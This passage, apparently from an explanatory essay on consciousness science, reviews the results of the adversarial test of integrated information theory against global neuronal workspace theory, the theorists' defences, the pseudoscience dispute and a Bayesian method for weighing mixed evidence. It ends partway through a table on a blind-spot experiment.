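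IIT's prediction that prefrontal recordings would not improve decoding held up for electrodes and MEG. For telling faces from objects, the electrode data were about 19,000 times more probable if adding prefrontal recordings did not improve decoding than if it did. For MEG, the factor was only about 3. With fMRI, adding prefrontal data improved accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, but Ferrante and colleagues discounted this result because IIT's prediction had concerned only the faster methods.

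This success gives IIT little advantage over GNWT. The posterior electrodes already allowed more than 95 percent accuracy for faces and objects, which left little room for improvement. GNWT's supporters could also accept the result, because workspace neurons are supposed to broadcast information, not add to it.

### How long the activity lasts

When someone looks at a face for a second and a half, they experience it for about that long. IIT's proponents therefore expected activity in the posterior cortex to continue until the face disappeared, while GNWT's proponents expected one ignition at the beginning and another at the end.

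Melloni and colleagues explain that GNWT's prediction rests on the idea that ignition marks an update to the brain's model of the world. A picture that stays the same is predictable from one moment to the next, so it requires no further updates and the workspace can process other things. Meanwhile, the brain may store the content silently through temporary changes in the strength of connections between neurons. The picture's disappearance is a new change, so it should trigger a second ignition. On this view, an experience can be continuous even though the activity behind it occurs in two short bursts.

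GNWT's proponents expected each burst to occur between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after the change that caused it. To distinguish the theories, the researchers examined three time windows after a picture appeared. The table shows which theory predicts activity in its favoured region during each window.

| Picture shown for | 0.8–1.0 seconds | 1.3–1.5 seconds | 1.8–2.0 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | GNWT | Neither | Neither |
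| 1.0 second | IIT | GNWT | Neither |
| 1.5 seconds | IIT | IIT | GNWT |

Under the agreed criteria, the results would count against IIT if the posterior cortex lacked lasting activity and lasting information about the content. They would count against GNWT if the prefrontal cortex did not respond at both the beginning and the end of the picture. A theory needed to succeed for only one feature of the picture, such as its category. The critical data came from pictures that were irrelevant to the task, because brain activity in response to them was least likely to be due to the task itself.

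#### Activity at single electrodes

For each electrode, the researchers compared statistical models of its activity in the three windows. One model followed IIT's pattern, another followed GNWT's, and others were based on neither theory.

In the posterior cortex, activity at 25 of 657 electrodes lasted as long as the picture did, as IIT predicted. Twelve of the 25 responded this way to every category and were mostly in early visual areas. The other 13 did so only for certain categories, mostly faces, and were in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. A stricter check for continuous activity confirmed 15 of the 25.

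These electrodes are less than 4 percent of all the posterior electrodes. Among 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 stayed active for as long as a face was visible, and most of the others responded only when it appeared. IIT met the criterion because some electrodes behaved as its proponents expected, but the criterion did not require many to do so.

None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex fitted GNWT's pattern. For each, the data were at least three times more probable under a model that did not assume a burst when the picture ended. Insensitive recordings are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers found responses to the beginning of a picture at 123 prefrontal electrodes, and the same analysis detected the double response at about ten electrodes in visual areas.

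They also tried several ways of finding a second burst that the main analysis might have missed. In one, they looked for even very short rises in activity during the expected period. Nine prefrontal electrodes responded after the picture appeared, but none responded after it disappeared. In another, they searched for prefrontal electrodes whose activity varied in any way with how long the picture lasted. They found one electrode, in the inferior frontal sulcus, that responded to both the picture's appearance and its disappearance, but the responses came after about 0.15 seconds, earlier than ignition should occur.

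#### Other signals

Under the preregistration, the theories' predictions could also be met in other signals, including the average voltage at each electrode. In that signal, a single prefrontal electrode fit GNWT's pattern. The supplementary results describe this as some support for the theory, though one electrode in 655 is weak evidence.

The researchers also examined the alpha rhythm, a slower oscillation that usually weakens when neurons become more active. With MEG, two areas at the front of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, fitted GNWT's pattern. But this result depended on the choice of time windows. In the preregistered windows, 14 of 15 posterior areas also fitted the double response that GNWT's proponents expected only in the prefrontal cortex, and just one fitted IIT's pattern. Because alpha responds slowly, they repeated the analysis with windows 0.2 seconds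 later. All 15 posterior areas then fitted IIT's pattern, and no prefrontal area fitted GNWT's. It would be unwise to rely on a result that changes so much with such a small adjustment, and the paper treats the MEG evidence on this question as inconclusive.

#### Information about the picture

Activity could last after its pattern stopped carrying information about the picture, so the researchers compared the patterns of activity across many electrodes. If a region carries information about category, the patterns for two faces should be more alike than the patterns for a face and an object. They made this comparison at every pair of moments to see whether the difference lasted, or appeared briefly at the beginning and again at the end.

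Activity in the posterior cortex differed between faces and objects for as long as the picture was visible, which fitted IIT better than GNWT. The result was similar for the identity of objects, letters and false fonts, but not for the identity of faces. Information about the orientation of a face was weak and disappeared after half a second, even when the face stayed visible for a second and a half. IIT still passed, because its prediction had to hold for only one feature. But Ferrante and colleagues call the orientation result an informative challenge for the theory, since people presumably continue to see which way a face is turned.

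In the prefrontal cortex, information about category appeared when the picture did, but not when it disappeared. There was no information about identity or orientation. The MEG data again supported neither theory. The parties had agreed that this comparison would be critical only for IIT, because content reappearing in the prefrontal cortex at the end of a picture is hard to detect. However, the lack of a burst of activity at that point was critical for GNWT.

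The consortium considers the missing second burst the most substantial challenge to GNWT. When a blank screen replaces a face, a person's experience changes abruptly, so the workspace should have responded. Two independent studies using comparable methods found similar results.

### Which areas synchronise

Both theories require brain areas to affect one another during an experience, but they differ on which areas. In IIT, the content of an experience depends on how the causes and effects of units in the posterior cortex overlap, and Melloni and colleagues expect this to appear as synchrony between nearby areas. When a person sees a face, areas that respond selectively to faces should synchronise with the early visual areas V1 and V2 and stay synchronised for as long as the face is visible. According to GNWT, the face areas should share their information with the prefrontal cortex, so the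 two should synchronise briefly during ignition, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears.

The test for synchrony was critical for both theories, and either would face a challenge if the researchers did not find the synchrony it required. They decided to look in the gamma band (fast rhythms) and, for GNWT, also in the somewhat slower beta band.

#### The preregistered measure

The preregistered measure is pairwise phase consistency (PPC). A brain rhythm rises and falls like a wave. On each trial, the researchers calculated how far the wave at one electrode was ahead of the wave at another, expressed as an angle θ. They then compared the angles from every pair of trials:

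PPC = 2 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ cos(θ*ⱼ* − θ*ₖ*)

Here *N* is the number of trials, and the sum covers every pair of trials *j* and *k*. If one wave leads the other by the same angle on every trial, each cosine is 1, so PPC is 1. If the angle varies at random, the cosines cancel out and PPC is close to 0. For face-selective electrodes, the researchers checked whether PPC was higher when people saw faces than when they saw objects, since the synchrony would be specific to the content only if it was.

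They found synchrony between category-selective electrodes and V1/V2, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred only at low frequencies, between 2 and 25 cycles a second. Most of it arose because both areas responded to the same picture at the same time, which can make two signals line up even if neither affects the other. They found no such synchrony between category-selective electrodes and the prefrontal cortex in the period that GNWT requires.

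With MEG, face-selective areas synchronised with both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex, but this synchronisation was again early, low-frequency and mostly due to the shared response to the picture. The preregistered measure therefore supported neither theory.

The evidence that synchrony was absent varied in strength. The Bayes factors ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 for the link between category-selective electrodes and V1/V2, and from 2.6 to 5.3 for the link to the prefrontal cortex. A factor of 1.15 means the data were almost equally probable with or without the synchrony.

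#### The exploratory measure

PPC depends on measuring the exact timing of each wave, which is difficult in noisy recordings. The researchers therefore also tried dynamic functional connectivity, which measures whether the signals at two places strengthen and weaken together. They first removed the part of the signal that was a direct response to the picture.

The electrode results now fitted GNWT. Both face-selective and object-selective areas were connected with the prefrontal cortex in the gamma band, at the time GNWT's proponents had expected. Object-selective electrodes were also connected with V1/V2, but only briefly, contrary to IIT's prediction. Face-selective electrodes showed little sign of a connection with V1/V2, though with a Bayes factor of 1.3, this result is almost no evidence either way.

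This match is weaker support for GNWT than success on the preregistered measure would have been, because the researchers had not preregistered this measure and the match could more easily be due to chance. With MEG, the same measure showed only brief, lower-frequency connections between face-selective areas and both the prefrontal cortex and V1/V2.

The researchers also used fMRI, which covers the whole cortex evenly, to find areas that followed the activity of the fusiform face area more closely when people looked at faces than when they looked at objects. They found V1/V2, the inferior frontal gyrus in the prefrontal cortex, and an area in the parietal cortex. Both theories are compatible with this result, and fMRI is too slow to show whether the connections were brief or lasting. The researchers detected the connections only by analysing relevant and irrelevant pictures together. When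 they analysed the two separately, they found only weak clusters, which did not survive correction for the number of places tested. They found no comparable connections for an area that responds to objects.

### Results by theory and prediction

Before seeing the data, the parties had decided which tests were critical, meaning that a failure would count heavily against the theory.

| Prediction | IIT | GNWT |
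|---|---|---|
| Content can be decoded from the favoured region | **Non-critical.** Passed: category and orientation were decodable from posterior regions, and adding prefrontal electrodes or MEG data did not help | **Critical.** Partly supported: category was decodable from the prefrontal cortex, but the evidence for orientation was inconclusive |
| Activity follows the course of the experience | **Critical.** Passed: 25 of 657 posterior electrodes tracked duration and information about category lasted, although information about orientation did not | **Critical** for activity, **non-critical** for content. Challenged: no prefrontal electrode had the expected high gamma response at both the beginning and the end |
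| The right areas synchronise | **Critical.** Failed: synchrony with V1/V2 was brief and mostly at low frequencies | **Critical.** Not supported by the preregistered measure, but partly supported by an exploratory one |

The consortium considers the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT because, in IIT, the state of the network, including its connections, determines what a person experiences. Lasting synchrony was also the most distinctive of IIT's three predictions. Proponents of recurrent processing theory would also expect to find the content of experience in the posterior cortex, and some theories that locate consciousness in sensory areas imply that activity there should last as long as the experience. So IIT's two successes give it little advantage over these theories, and its failure does not affect them much.

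Some higher-order theories, like GNWT, imply that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, so the failure to find identity and orientation there is a problem for them too. Other higher-order theories are compatible with the result because they hold that the content is in visual areas and the prefrontal cortex only makes it conscious.

### The limits of the experiment

Sparse recordings from V1/V2 weaken the evidence against IIT's synchrony prediction. The connectivity analysis used 472 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex but only 12 in V1/V2, so the data on face-selective and object-selective connections with V1/V2 came from four patients. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the null result, although they argue that their study provided the best conditions so far for testing the prediction. MEG covered V1/V2 in all 65 participants, but it could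 not fully make up for the lack of electrodes because the gamma signals it picks up through the skull are weak. The finding that prefrontal electrodes did not respond when a picture disappeared is better supported, since it comes from 655 electrodes in 31 patients.

The researchers list other limits. Participants may have paid some attention to the category of the pictures even when it was irrelevant, so task-related activity could have contributed to the category results, though it could not have affected the orientation and duration results in the same way. A few features of a grey picture are also far from the full richness of an experience. The implanted electrodes recorded groups of neurons, and combining their signals might lose information carried by single cells. The researchers suggest that ongoing work with animals could help with this last problem.

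The criteria were also lenient in that evidence for any one feature was often enough to keep a theory from failing. IIT could therefore pass the duration test without lasting information about orientation.

### What clearly seen pictures can tell us

Most earlier experiments compared pictures that people saw with pictures that they missed. This one had no unseen pictures, and Ferrante and colleagues anticipate the objection that they studied stimulus processing rather than consciousness. They reply that they were testing whether the mechanisms proposed by the two theories are necessary, not trying to discover the neural correlates of consciousness.

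Clearly seen pictures can be used to test the theories without unseen pictures for comparison. If a theory implies that every experience requires a certain kind of brain activity, a single clear experience without that activity counts against it.

The successes are harder to interpret. IIT's proponents expected the posterior cortex to stay active for as long as a face was on the screen, but a light meter pointed at the screen would also track how long the face was there. Some of the 25 electrodes were in early visual areas, where activity may follow the image reaching the eye whether or not the person is aware of it. Showing that the activity goes with the experience would require keeping the picture the same and changing only whether people see it. The consortium's second experiment used a video game for this purpose.

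The failures also depend on an assumption about what people experienced. The prefrontal cortex appeared to lack information about which way a face was turned, but this counts against GNWT only if participants were conscious of the orientation. They would almost certainly have seen it if they had looked for it, but their task gave them no reason to look, and nobody asked about it. Asking after each picture would have settled the matter, but it would also have made orientation part of the task, so any prefrontal activity might have been due to the question.

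## What the failed predictions did to the two theories

Boly, Dehaene, Koch and Tononi approved the tests before anyone collected data, and all four went on defending their theories after the results came in. In the supplement to the paper by Ferrante and colleagues, Boly, Koch and Tononi replied for IIT and Dehaene replied for GNWT. Defending a theory after a failed prediction can be reasonable, but the defence should be consistent with what its defenders agreed to beforehand.

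### How IIT's proponents read the results

Boly, Koch and Tononi count two of IIT's three predictions as supported. Decoding worked best from the posterior cortex, and some posterior activity lasted as long as the picture was shown. They conclude that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness, and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary.

The results do not go that far, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex that responded when the pictures appeared. The experiment therefore could not show whether people would see a face without one. Boly, Koch and Tononi predict that they would, apart from any aspects of the experience that prefrontal areas contribute. Testing this would require inactivating the prefrontal cortex while leaving the posterior cortex alone. The parties had also agreed that decoding was not a critical test of IIT, so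 its success gives the theory little support, given that a failure would not have weakened it much.

IIT's failed prediction was that face-selective areas would stay synchronised with the early visual areas V1 and V2 for as long as a face was visible. Boly, Koch and Tononi think the failure may well be due to sparse electrodes, since surgeons had placed only 12 in V1/V2. The theorists had agreed to rely on implanted electrodes, knowing that doctors would choose the sites, but nobody could have known that so few would end up in V1/V2. Some of the evidence that synchrony was absent was also very weak. IIT's proponents can accept electrodes from early visual areas as evidence of lasting activity without being inconsistent, because it takes far fewer electrodes to show that something exists than to show that it doesn't.

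Their suggestion about frequency is weaker. They had predicted synchrony in the gamma band because gamma activity is closely linked to the firing of neurons, which IIT treats as part of the substrate of consciousness. They now say that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies, and note that the consortium found some at 2 to 25 cycles per second between category-selective areas and V1/V2. But the prediction would still fail at those frequencies, because it said the synchrony would last, and this synchrony ended well before the pictures disappeared. Most of it also came from the two areas responding to the same picture.

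Boly, Koch and Tononi also complain that the consortium did not follow the preregistered rule for choosing electrodes. By their account, the rule allowed only category-selective electrodes that stayed above their resting level in three separate time windows, the last ending 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. The consortium instead accepted electrodes whose activity rose in any one window. This may have brought in areas that have little to do with the experience and made the synchrony look brief.

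Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they relaxed the requirement because there were so few electrodes, and report similar results using only "activated" ones. This only partly answers the complaint, since an electrode can become active without staying active. But the strict rule would have left very little to analyse. Few face-selective electrodes stayed active while a face was visible, and Boly, Koch and Tononi themselves say that only a minority of the 12 electrodes in V1/V2 stayed active on longer trials. The electrode data could therefore hardly test this prediction under either rule.

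MEG covered V1/V2 in every participant, but IIT's proponents object to that analysis too. The researchers chose the areas to compare by their overall response to the pictures, not by their gamma activity. Boly, Koch and Tononi argue that this probably mixed areas that became more active with areas that became less active, while their prediction concerned only areas that became more active.

Finally, they offer an explanation for why information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. Even when people try to look at one point, their eyes make tiny movements, and these seem to have become more frequent after the first half second. Each movement shifts the image slightly, so different neurons in V1/V2 would take over. The agreed criteria did not allow for this. Information about the identity of objects lasted in the same recordings, although the eyes presumably moved then too.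 That would fit their explanation if identity depends more on higher visual areas, which are less sensitive to an object's exact position.

### How GNWT can be defended

GNWT's supporters can point out that prefrontal activity carried information about a picture's category whether or not the picture mattered to the task. The exploratory measure also showed connections between the prefrontal cortex and face and object areas at the time the theory requires. These results look like ignition, and they are evidence against the view that prefrontal activity reflects only the task.

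Dehaene has not given up ignition. Dehaene (2026) presents it as a key prediction of GNWT in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, the slides of another lecture at the Collège de France. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the neural signatures of conscious access are "now well established", and list ignition first. The works they cite for this all appeared before the *Nature* paper. Relying on the older evidence is defensible up to a point, because it concerns stimuli that cross the threshold between unseen and seen, and the joint experiment had no unseen pictures.

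A defender of GNWT might explain the missing response at the end of a picture by saying that participants did not notice the change. According to GNWT, the workspace holds one content at a time, so people who had already dismissed a picture as irrelevant may have been thinking about something else. Nobody asked them whether they had noticed the picture disappear.

This defence does not fit well with what Dehaene had agreed to. The prediction contained no condition about noticing, and the parties had chosen the irrelevant pictures as the critical test, although people had the least reason to attend to them. When participants were searching for a target, information about the category of relevant pictures was stronger and lasted longer in the prefrontal cortex, but it still didn't return when the picture disappeared. A large picture that vanishes from an otherwise empty screen is hard to miss.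 If nobody measures what participants notice, a defender could explain away any missing signal in the prefrontal cortex in the same way.

Insensitive equipment is not a good explanation for the missing response either, because the prefrontal electrodes did pick up a response when the pictures appeared. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

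GNWT has a better defence for the missing information about orientation and identity. Each implanted electrode averages the activity of many neurons, so if neurons that prefer left-facing pictures are mixed with neurons that prefer right-facing ones, their signals may cancel out. Ferrante and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers decoded spontaneous changes in what monkeys saw from the activity of their prefrontal neurons, without requiring a report. However, Dehaene and the other theorists had accepted the three recording methods in advance as the most powerful and conclusive combination. The same electrodes also revealed the category of a picture, though that doesn't guarantee they could reveal finer details.

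The evidence against GNWT's prediction about what happens when a picture disappears is still stronger than the evidence against IIT's prediction about synchrony, which comes from far fewer electrodes.

### Lakatos on good and bad repairs

Ferrante and colleagues took their approach to failed predictions from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought that scientists work within research programmes, each with a core that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He considered this normal. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments led to new predictions and some of those came true, and degenerating if its supporters only kept adjusting it to fit results they already had.

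Astronomers trying to protect Newton's laws made both kinds of repair. Proposing Neptune was a good one, because they calculated where to look for the planet before anyone identified it. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of those calculations, then proposed another planet to explain the extra shift in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could confirm that it existed. Others suggested a cloud of dust near the Sun and chose its density to fit the orbit.

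Lakatos also held that a failed prediction alone does not overthrow a programme. He thought scientists should replace a programme when a rival explains everything it explained and makes new predictions, some of which are confirmed. By this standard, the joint experiment could not have eliminated either theory, because neither did well enough to replace the other.

The consortium emphasised one part of this approach, the idea that failed predictions are more informative than successful ones. Lakatos gave more weight to surprising predictions that succeed, and the joint experiment produced few of those. Other theories share the predictions that IIT got right. The failed predictions, IIT's lasting synchrony and GNWT's second ignition, were more distinctive.

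For this reason, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige are only partly right that an adversarial test counts against a class of prediction, not a theory. Their point holds for the claim that the prefrontal cortex contains the details of what people see, which some higher-order theories share, but much less for IIT's claim about synchrony, which few other theories require.

Each of the repairs available to the two sides could still turn out to be good if the theory's supporters commit to a new prediction, such as those in the last column of this table.

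| What failed | Possible repair | A prediction that would test the repair |
|---|---|---|
| IIT: lasting synchrony with V1/V2 | There were too few electrodes in V1/V2 | Dense recordings there will show gamma synchrony for as long as the subject sees the face |
| IIT: lasting synchrony with V1/V2 | The synchrony occurs at lower frequencies | Low-frequency synchrony will last as long as the face does, even after researchers remove the shared response to the picture |
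| IIT: lasting information about orientation | Small eye movements shifted the image | The information will last if equipment keeps the image still on the retina |
| GNWT: ignition when the picture disappears | Participants did not notice the disappearance | Ignition will occur when people notice it and not when they miss it |
| GNWT: orientation and identity in the prefrontal cortex | Electrodes average over neurons that carry different details | Recordings from many single prefrontal neurons will reveal these details even when they are irrelevant to the task |
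| GNWT: orientation and identity in the prefrontal cortex | The prefrontal cortex broadcasts only categories | Specific areas elsewhere in the workspace will broadcast the details |

IIT's proponents have called for animal experiments with denser recordings from V1/V2. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Tononi and Koch as well as Lionel Naccache, one of GNWT's main proponents.

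The core claims of both theories do little to determine how to revise them after a failed prediction, and more data alone won't change that. Nobody can calculate phi for a real cortex, so IIT's proponents cannot derive from the theory whether the synchrony should occur in the gamma band or at lower frequencies. Similarly, GNWT's workspace extends beyond the prefrontal cortex, so its supporters can look in the rest of the network for any detail of an experience that the prefrontal cortex lacks. Rony Hirschhorn, a member of the consortium, said on The Transmitter's podcast that both theories "have some homework to do".

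### The wager and the open letter

When the consortium presented its results in New York in June 2023, Koch settled a 1998 bet with the philosopher David Chalmers, who had wagered that science would not locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. The stake was a crate of fine wine, and Nautilus reports that Koch handed Chalmers a bottle of Madeira on stage.

Koch conceded that researchers had not yet found the neural basis of consciousness, but this did not require him to give up IIT. The experiment gave him reason to concede, since the leading theorists still disagreed about whether to look at the front or the back of the brain. Some coverage portrayed IIT as the winner of the evening, but Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that there had been no winner.

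According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the neuroscientist Megan Peters was frustrated that most reports mentioned only two theories out of dozens. She became angrier when journalists called IIT "leading", "dominant" or "well-established". Hakwan Lau, her former mentor, began to draft a public protest. He told the magazine that the problem had been building for a decade.

More than 100 academics signed the resulting open letter, which appeared in September 2023 and called IIT pseudoscience. They argued, among other things, that the joint experiment had not tested the theory's fundamentals (Zimmer, 2025). Tononi dismissed the criticism as having "much fervor and little fact".

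The signatories were right about the limits of what the experiment tested, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge. But the same limits apply to GNWT, which the letter did not call pseudoscience. Critics who dismiss IIT's successes on the grounds that the experiment did not bear on the theory's core cannot count its failure on synchrony as evidence against that core.

### Whether IIT's core can be tested

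In March 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a longer version of the critics' case, signed by a large group that included Lau and Joseph LeDoux, both known for work on higher-order theories. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* argues that IIT is unscientific because its core claims can't be tested even in principle.

Some of the obstacles to testing IIT are only practical. Computing phi for a human cortex is far beyond any computer, but a theory is not unscientific just because its equations are hard to solve. If researchers could compute the cause-effect structure of a person's main complex, they could derive from it how an image should look to that person and compare that prediction with the person's report. Some of IIT's core claims about people who can report are therefore testable in principle.

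The critics have a stronger case about systems that cannot report. IIT implies that a computer with present-day hardware would experience nothing even if it behaved exactly like a person, and that some very simple systems have a little experience. No behaviour could confirm or refute either claim. A related objection, the unfolding argument, concerns systems that behave identically although only some have the feedback that IIT requires.

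IIT's proponents also claim that experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. Even if the two always occurred together, a dualist could say that one merely accompanies the other. But the same objection applies to any claim that experience is identical to something physical, such as the availability of information throughout the brain. If it made a theory unscientific, most theories of consciousness would be unscientific. GNWT's defenders can avoid the objection by limiting their theory to access consciousness, which shows up in what people can do and say, but IIT's proponents can't, because they set out to explain what experience is like.

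Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*. They argue that IIT begins with consciousness, which is subjective, and accounts for it in objective, testable terms. They see the attack as a symptom of a crisis in what they call the dominant computational-functionalist paradigm, the view that a system is conscious if it carries out the right computations, whatever it is made of.

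This reply explains part of the disagreement. People who think experience depends on computation will find it absurd that two machines could do exactly the same things while only one of them was conscious. Tononi and his colleagues do not find this absurd, because they never assumed that experience depends on what a system does. But the reply does not show how to test their conclusion.

In a third contribution, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assess the charge of pseudoscience and look for lessons the field can take from the dispute. The title suggests that they want to move beyond the labels on both sides.

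Lakatos offers a way to do that, since he meant his account of research programmes to help separate science from pseudoscience. He expected scientists to shield their core from refutation, so he would not have condemned a programme just because its core was untestable. He would have asked whether the core keeps leading to new predictions and whether they succeed. IIT's core has led to some, such as the prediction that perceived space should be distorted near the blind spot, which its rivals give little reason to expect. But other theories can also explain most of its successes so far. That record doesn't justify calling IIT either well-established or pseudoscience. The critics had better grounds for complaining about the press coverage than for calling IIT pseudoscience.

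### Whether experience is a continuous stream

Alternatively, both sides may have accepted a mistaken premise. Michael Pitts, who led the consortium with Melloni and Mudrik, and the philosopher Francis Fallon, who also took part, suggest this in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026). They believe consciousness science has reached an impasse, partly because of the common assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations. They suggest that experience may instead have an uneven, offbeat rhythm, like ragtime.

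The joint experiment depended on both camps accepting that someone who looks at a face for a second and a half experiences it for about that long. Each camp then predicted how the brain would keep the experience going.

If people experience the face only now and then during that time, the posterior activity that lasted as long as the picture may have tracked the picture rather than the experience, which would weaken IIT's success. The brief prefrontal burst might then cover most of what the person experienced, and the missing second burst would be less of a problem for GNWT if people often didn't experience the face disappearing.

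People's conviction that their experience is continuous is not strong evidence that it is. Most people also think they see a wide area sharply at any one moment, but they change their minds when Schwitzgebel asks them to check. When people ask themselves whether they are still experiencing the face, they probably will be, because the question directs their attention to it. This is a bigger problem for IIT than for GNWT, because IIT's proponents rely on introspection for their axioms and treat the feeling that time flows as something the theory must explain.

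Still, defenders of almost any theory could excuse a failed prediction by proposing a gap in experience that nobody can notice. Testing the idea requires a way to tell when an experience occurs that does not depend on the brain activity the idea is supposed to explain. For example, researchers could make a small change to a face at an unpredictable moment and see whether people miss it more often at some moments than at others. Even then, a critic could say that people experienced the change but failed to register it, which would bring back the dispute between GNWT's supporters and those who think people experience more than they can report.

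### Whether the field needs these theories

The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen draw a more drastic conclusion in "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?", published in *Neuron* in October 2026. Goodale is a former president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, and Owen is its president-elect. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that the article's working title was "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit".

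Goodale and Owen point out that the joint experiment challenged predictions of both theories but left the theories largely intact. They think the theories' core claims are often too vague or flexible to fail decisively. They write, "Negative findings become 'implementation problems,' contradictory data become 'boundary conditions'". They argue that researchers should instead collect solid data and build new theories on them.

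As an example of the research they want, Goodale and Owen cite Owen's work with patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no outward sign of awareness. About twenty years ago, Owen's team asked one such patient, lying in a scanner, to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. Later, some patients used these mental tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. The research began with the practical question of whether scans could reveal awareness that bedside tests miss, and Goodale and Owen stress that no grand theory had predicted the result.

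Goodale and Owen's description of how theorists handle failure fits much of what happened after the joint experiment. IIT's proponents did blame the implementation, specifically the frequency band and the choice of sites. But Goodale and Owen overlook that some of these complaints were justified. With so few electrodes in V1/V2, it would have been a mistake to abandon IIT because of the missing synchrony.

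Highfield cites Seth for the opposite view, that the exercise was worthwhile because it sharpened the theories. Cleeremans and colleagues also see progress in the field's gradual move from looking for neural correlates to developing testable theories.

Collecting data first is also less new than it sounds. In most of the experiments that Yaron and colleagues reviewed, researchers had not set out to test a theory's prediction, and many brought in a theory only to interpret their findings. This produced a large body of data that nearly every theorist could interpret as support. Owen's result also needed interpretation. His team concluded that the patient was aware because she had followed an instruction, which most people accept as a sign of consciousness whatever theory they hold. When a patient doesn't respond in the scanner, this reasoning can't show whether the patient is unconscious or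 only unable to do the task. To find out, a doctor needs some account of what consciousness requires of a brain.

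## Putting a number on mixed evidence

Ferrante and colleagues left the verdict to readers and warned that people's earlier beliefs and motives affect how they weigh evidence. They called for a formal framework that would combine results like theirs into a single measure. It would need to account for how central each prediction is to its theory, measurement error, and whether different samples agree.

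Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, had already proposed a candidate. They argue that adversarial collaboration has gained little ground in neuroscience because researchers worry too much about whether a study can falsify a theory. In their approach, a study only has to change how much credence the theories deserve. Theorists say beforehand how probable each outcome is if their theory is true, and Bayes' rule then turns the actual outcome into a new credence:

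credence after = credence before × (probability of the outcome if the theory is true ÷ overall probability of the outcome)

A theory gains credence if the observed outcome was more probable under that theory than on average across all the theories, weighted by their prior credences, and loses credence if it was less probable. An indecisive study shifts the credences only slightly, but the shifts from many studies accumulate.

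### A failed prediction, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. If a theory's core and its implementation are both right, a certain signal should appear when people see a face. Anna gives the core a probability of 0.5. She gives the implementation a probability of 0.6 if the core is right.

1. Anna works out how probable each possibility is. Core and implementation are both true with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The core is true and the implementation false with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The core is false with a probability of 0.50.
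2. She writes down how probable it is that the signal fails to appear. If core and implementation are both true, this is 0.2, because the equipment might miss the signal. Otherwise it is 0.9, because something else might produce a similar signal.
3. The experiment finds no signal. Anna multiplies the numbers for each possibility and adds up the results. The total, 0.69, is how probable she should have considered this outcome.
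4. She divides each product by 0.69, so that her credences add up to 1 again.

| Possibility | Before | Probability of no signal | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core and implementation true | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Core true, implementation false | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Core false | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Anna's credence in the core falls from 0.50 to 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.35, while her credence in the core and implementation together falls from 0.30 to 0.09. Her credence in the core falls less because the core could be true without the implementation, and in that case the missing signal would not be surprising.

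Even if further experiments ruled out this implementation completely, Anna's credence in the core would fall only to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.50), or about 0.29. To lower it further, researchers would have to test other implementations. Goodale and Owen complain that failed predictions leave the grand theories largely intact, but as Anna's case shows, this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly.

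Ben, who favours the theory, starts with a credence of 0.9 in the core. If he accepts Anna's other numbers, he ends at 0.83. They still disagree, but the result is equally strong evidence against the core for both. The missing signal was 0.9 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.9, times as probable if the core is false as if it is true. A consortium could publish this Bayes factor and let readers apply it to their own starting credences.

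If the signal had appeared, Anna's credence in the core would have risen from 0.50 to 0.84. The core could gain 0.34 but lose only 0.15. Anna considered the failure more than twice as probable as the success, and when weighted by these probabilities, the possible gain and loss are equal.

The philosopher Robert Chis-Ciure shows in *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) that if one outcome would support a claim, some other outcome must count against it. He thinks theorists often ignore this by crediting successes to the whole theory and blaming failures on the implementation or the equipment. For example, Dehaene argued in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that the experiment could not test IIT's mathematical core. Yet by Chis-Ciure's account, Dehaene took the brief prefrontal ignition as confirming the workspace account and blamed the failures on the electrodes. Anna cannot do this, because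 if the signal would have raised her credence in the core, its absence must lower that credence, if only a little.

### The first planned use

The Bayes factors in the *Nature* paper measure the evidence on narrower questions than Anna's, such as whether a set of electrodes carried information about orientation. They do not measure how much the results should change anyone's credence in IIT or GNWT.

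The INTREPID consortium is testing IIT against two predictive processing theories, active inference and neurorepresentationalism, and plans to use the method of Corcoran and colleagues to compare whole theories. Active inference holds that a person's experience changes only when the brain selects an action, or a shift of attention, to reduce its uncertainty. Neurorepresentationalism holds that experience arises when the brain combines inferences at several levels and across the senses.

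In the blind-spot experiment, for example, two dots lie on either side of the blind spot. Abbatecola and colleagues list what each theory's proponents expect in this case and how confident those proponents are.

| Theory | Expected distance between the dots | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Shorter | Medium |
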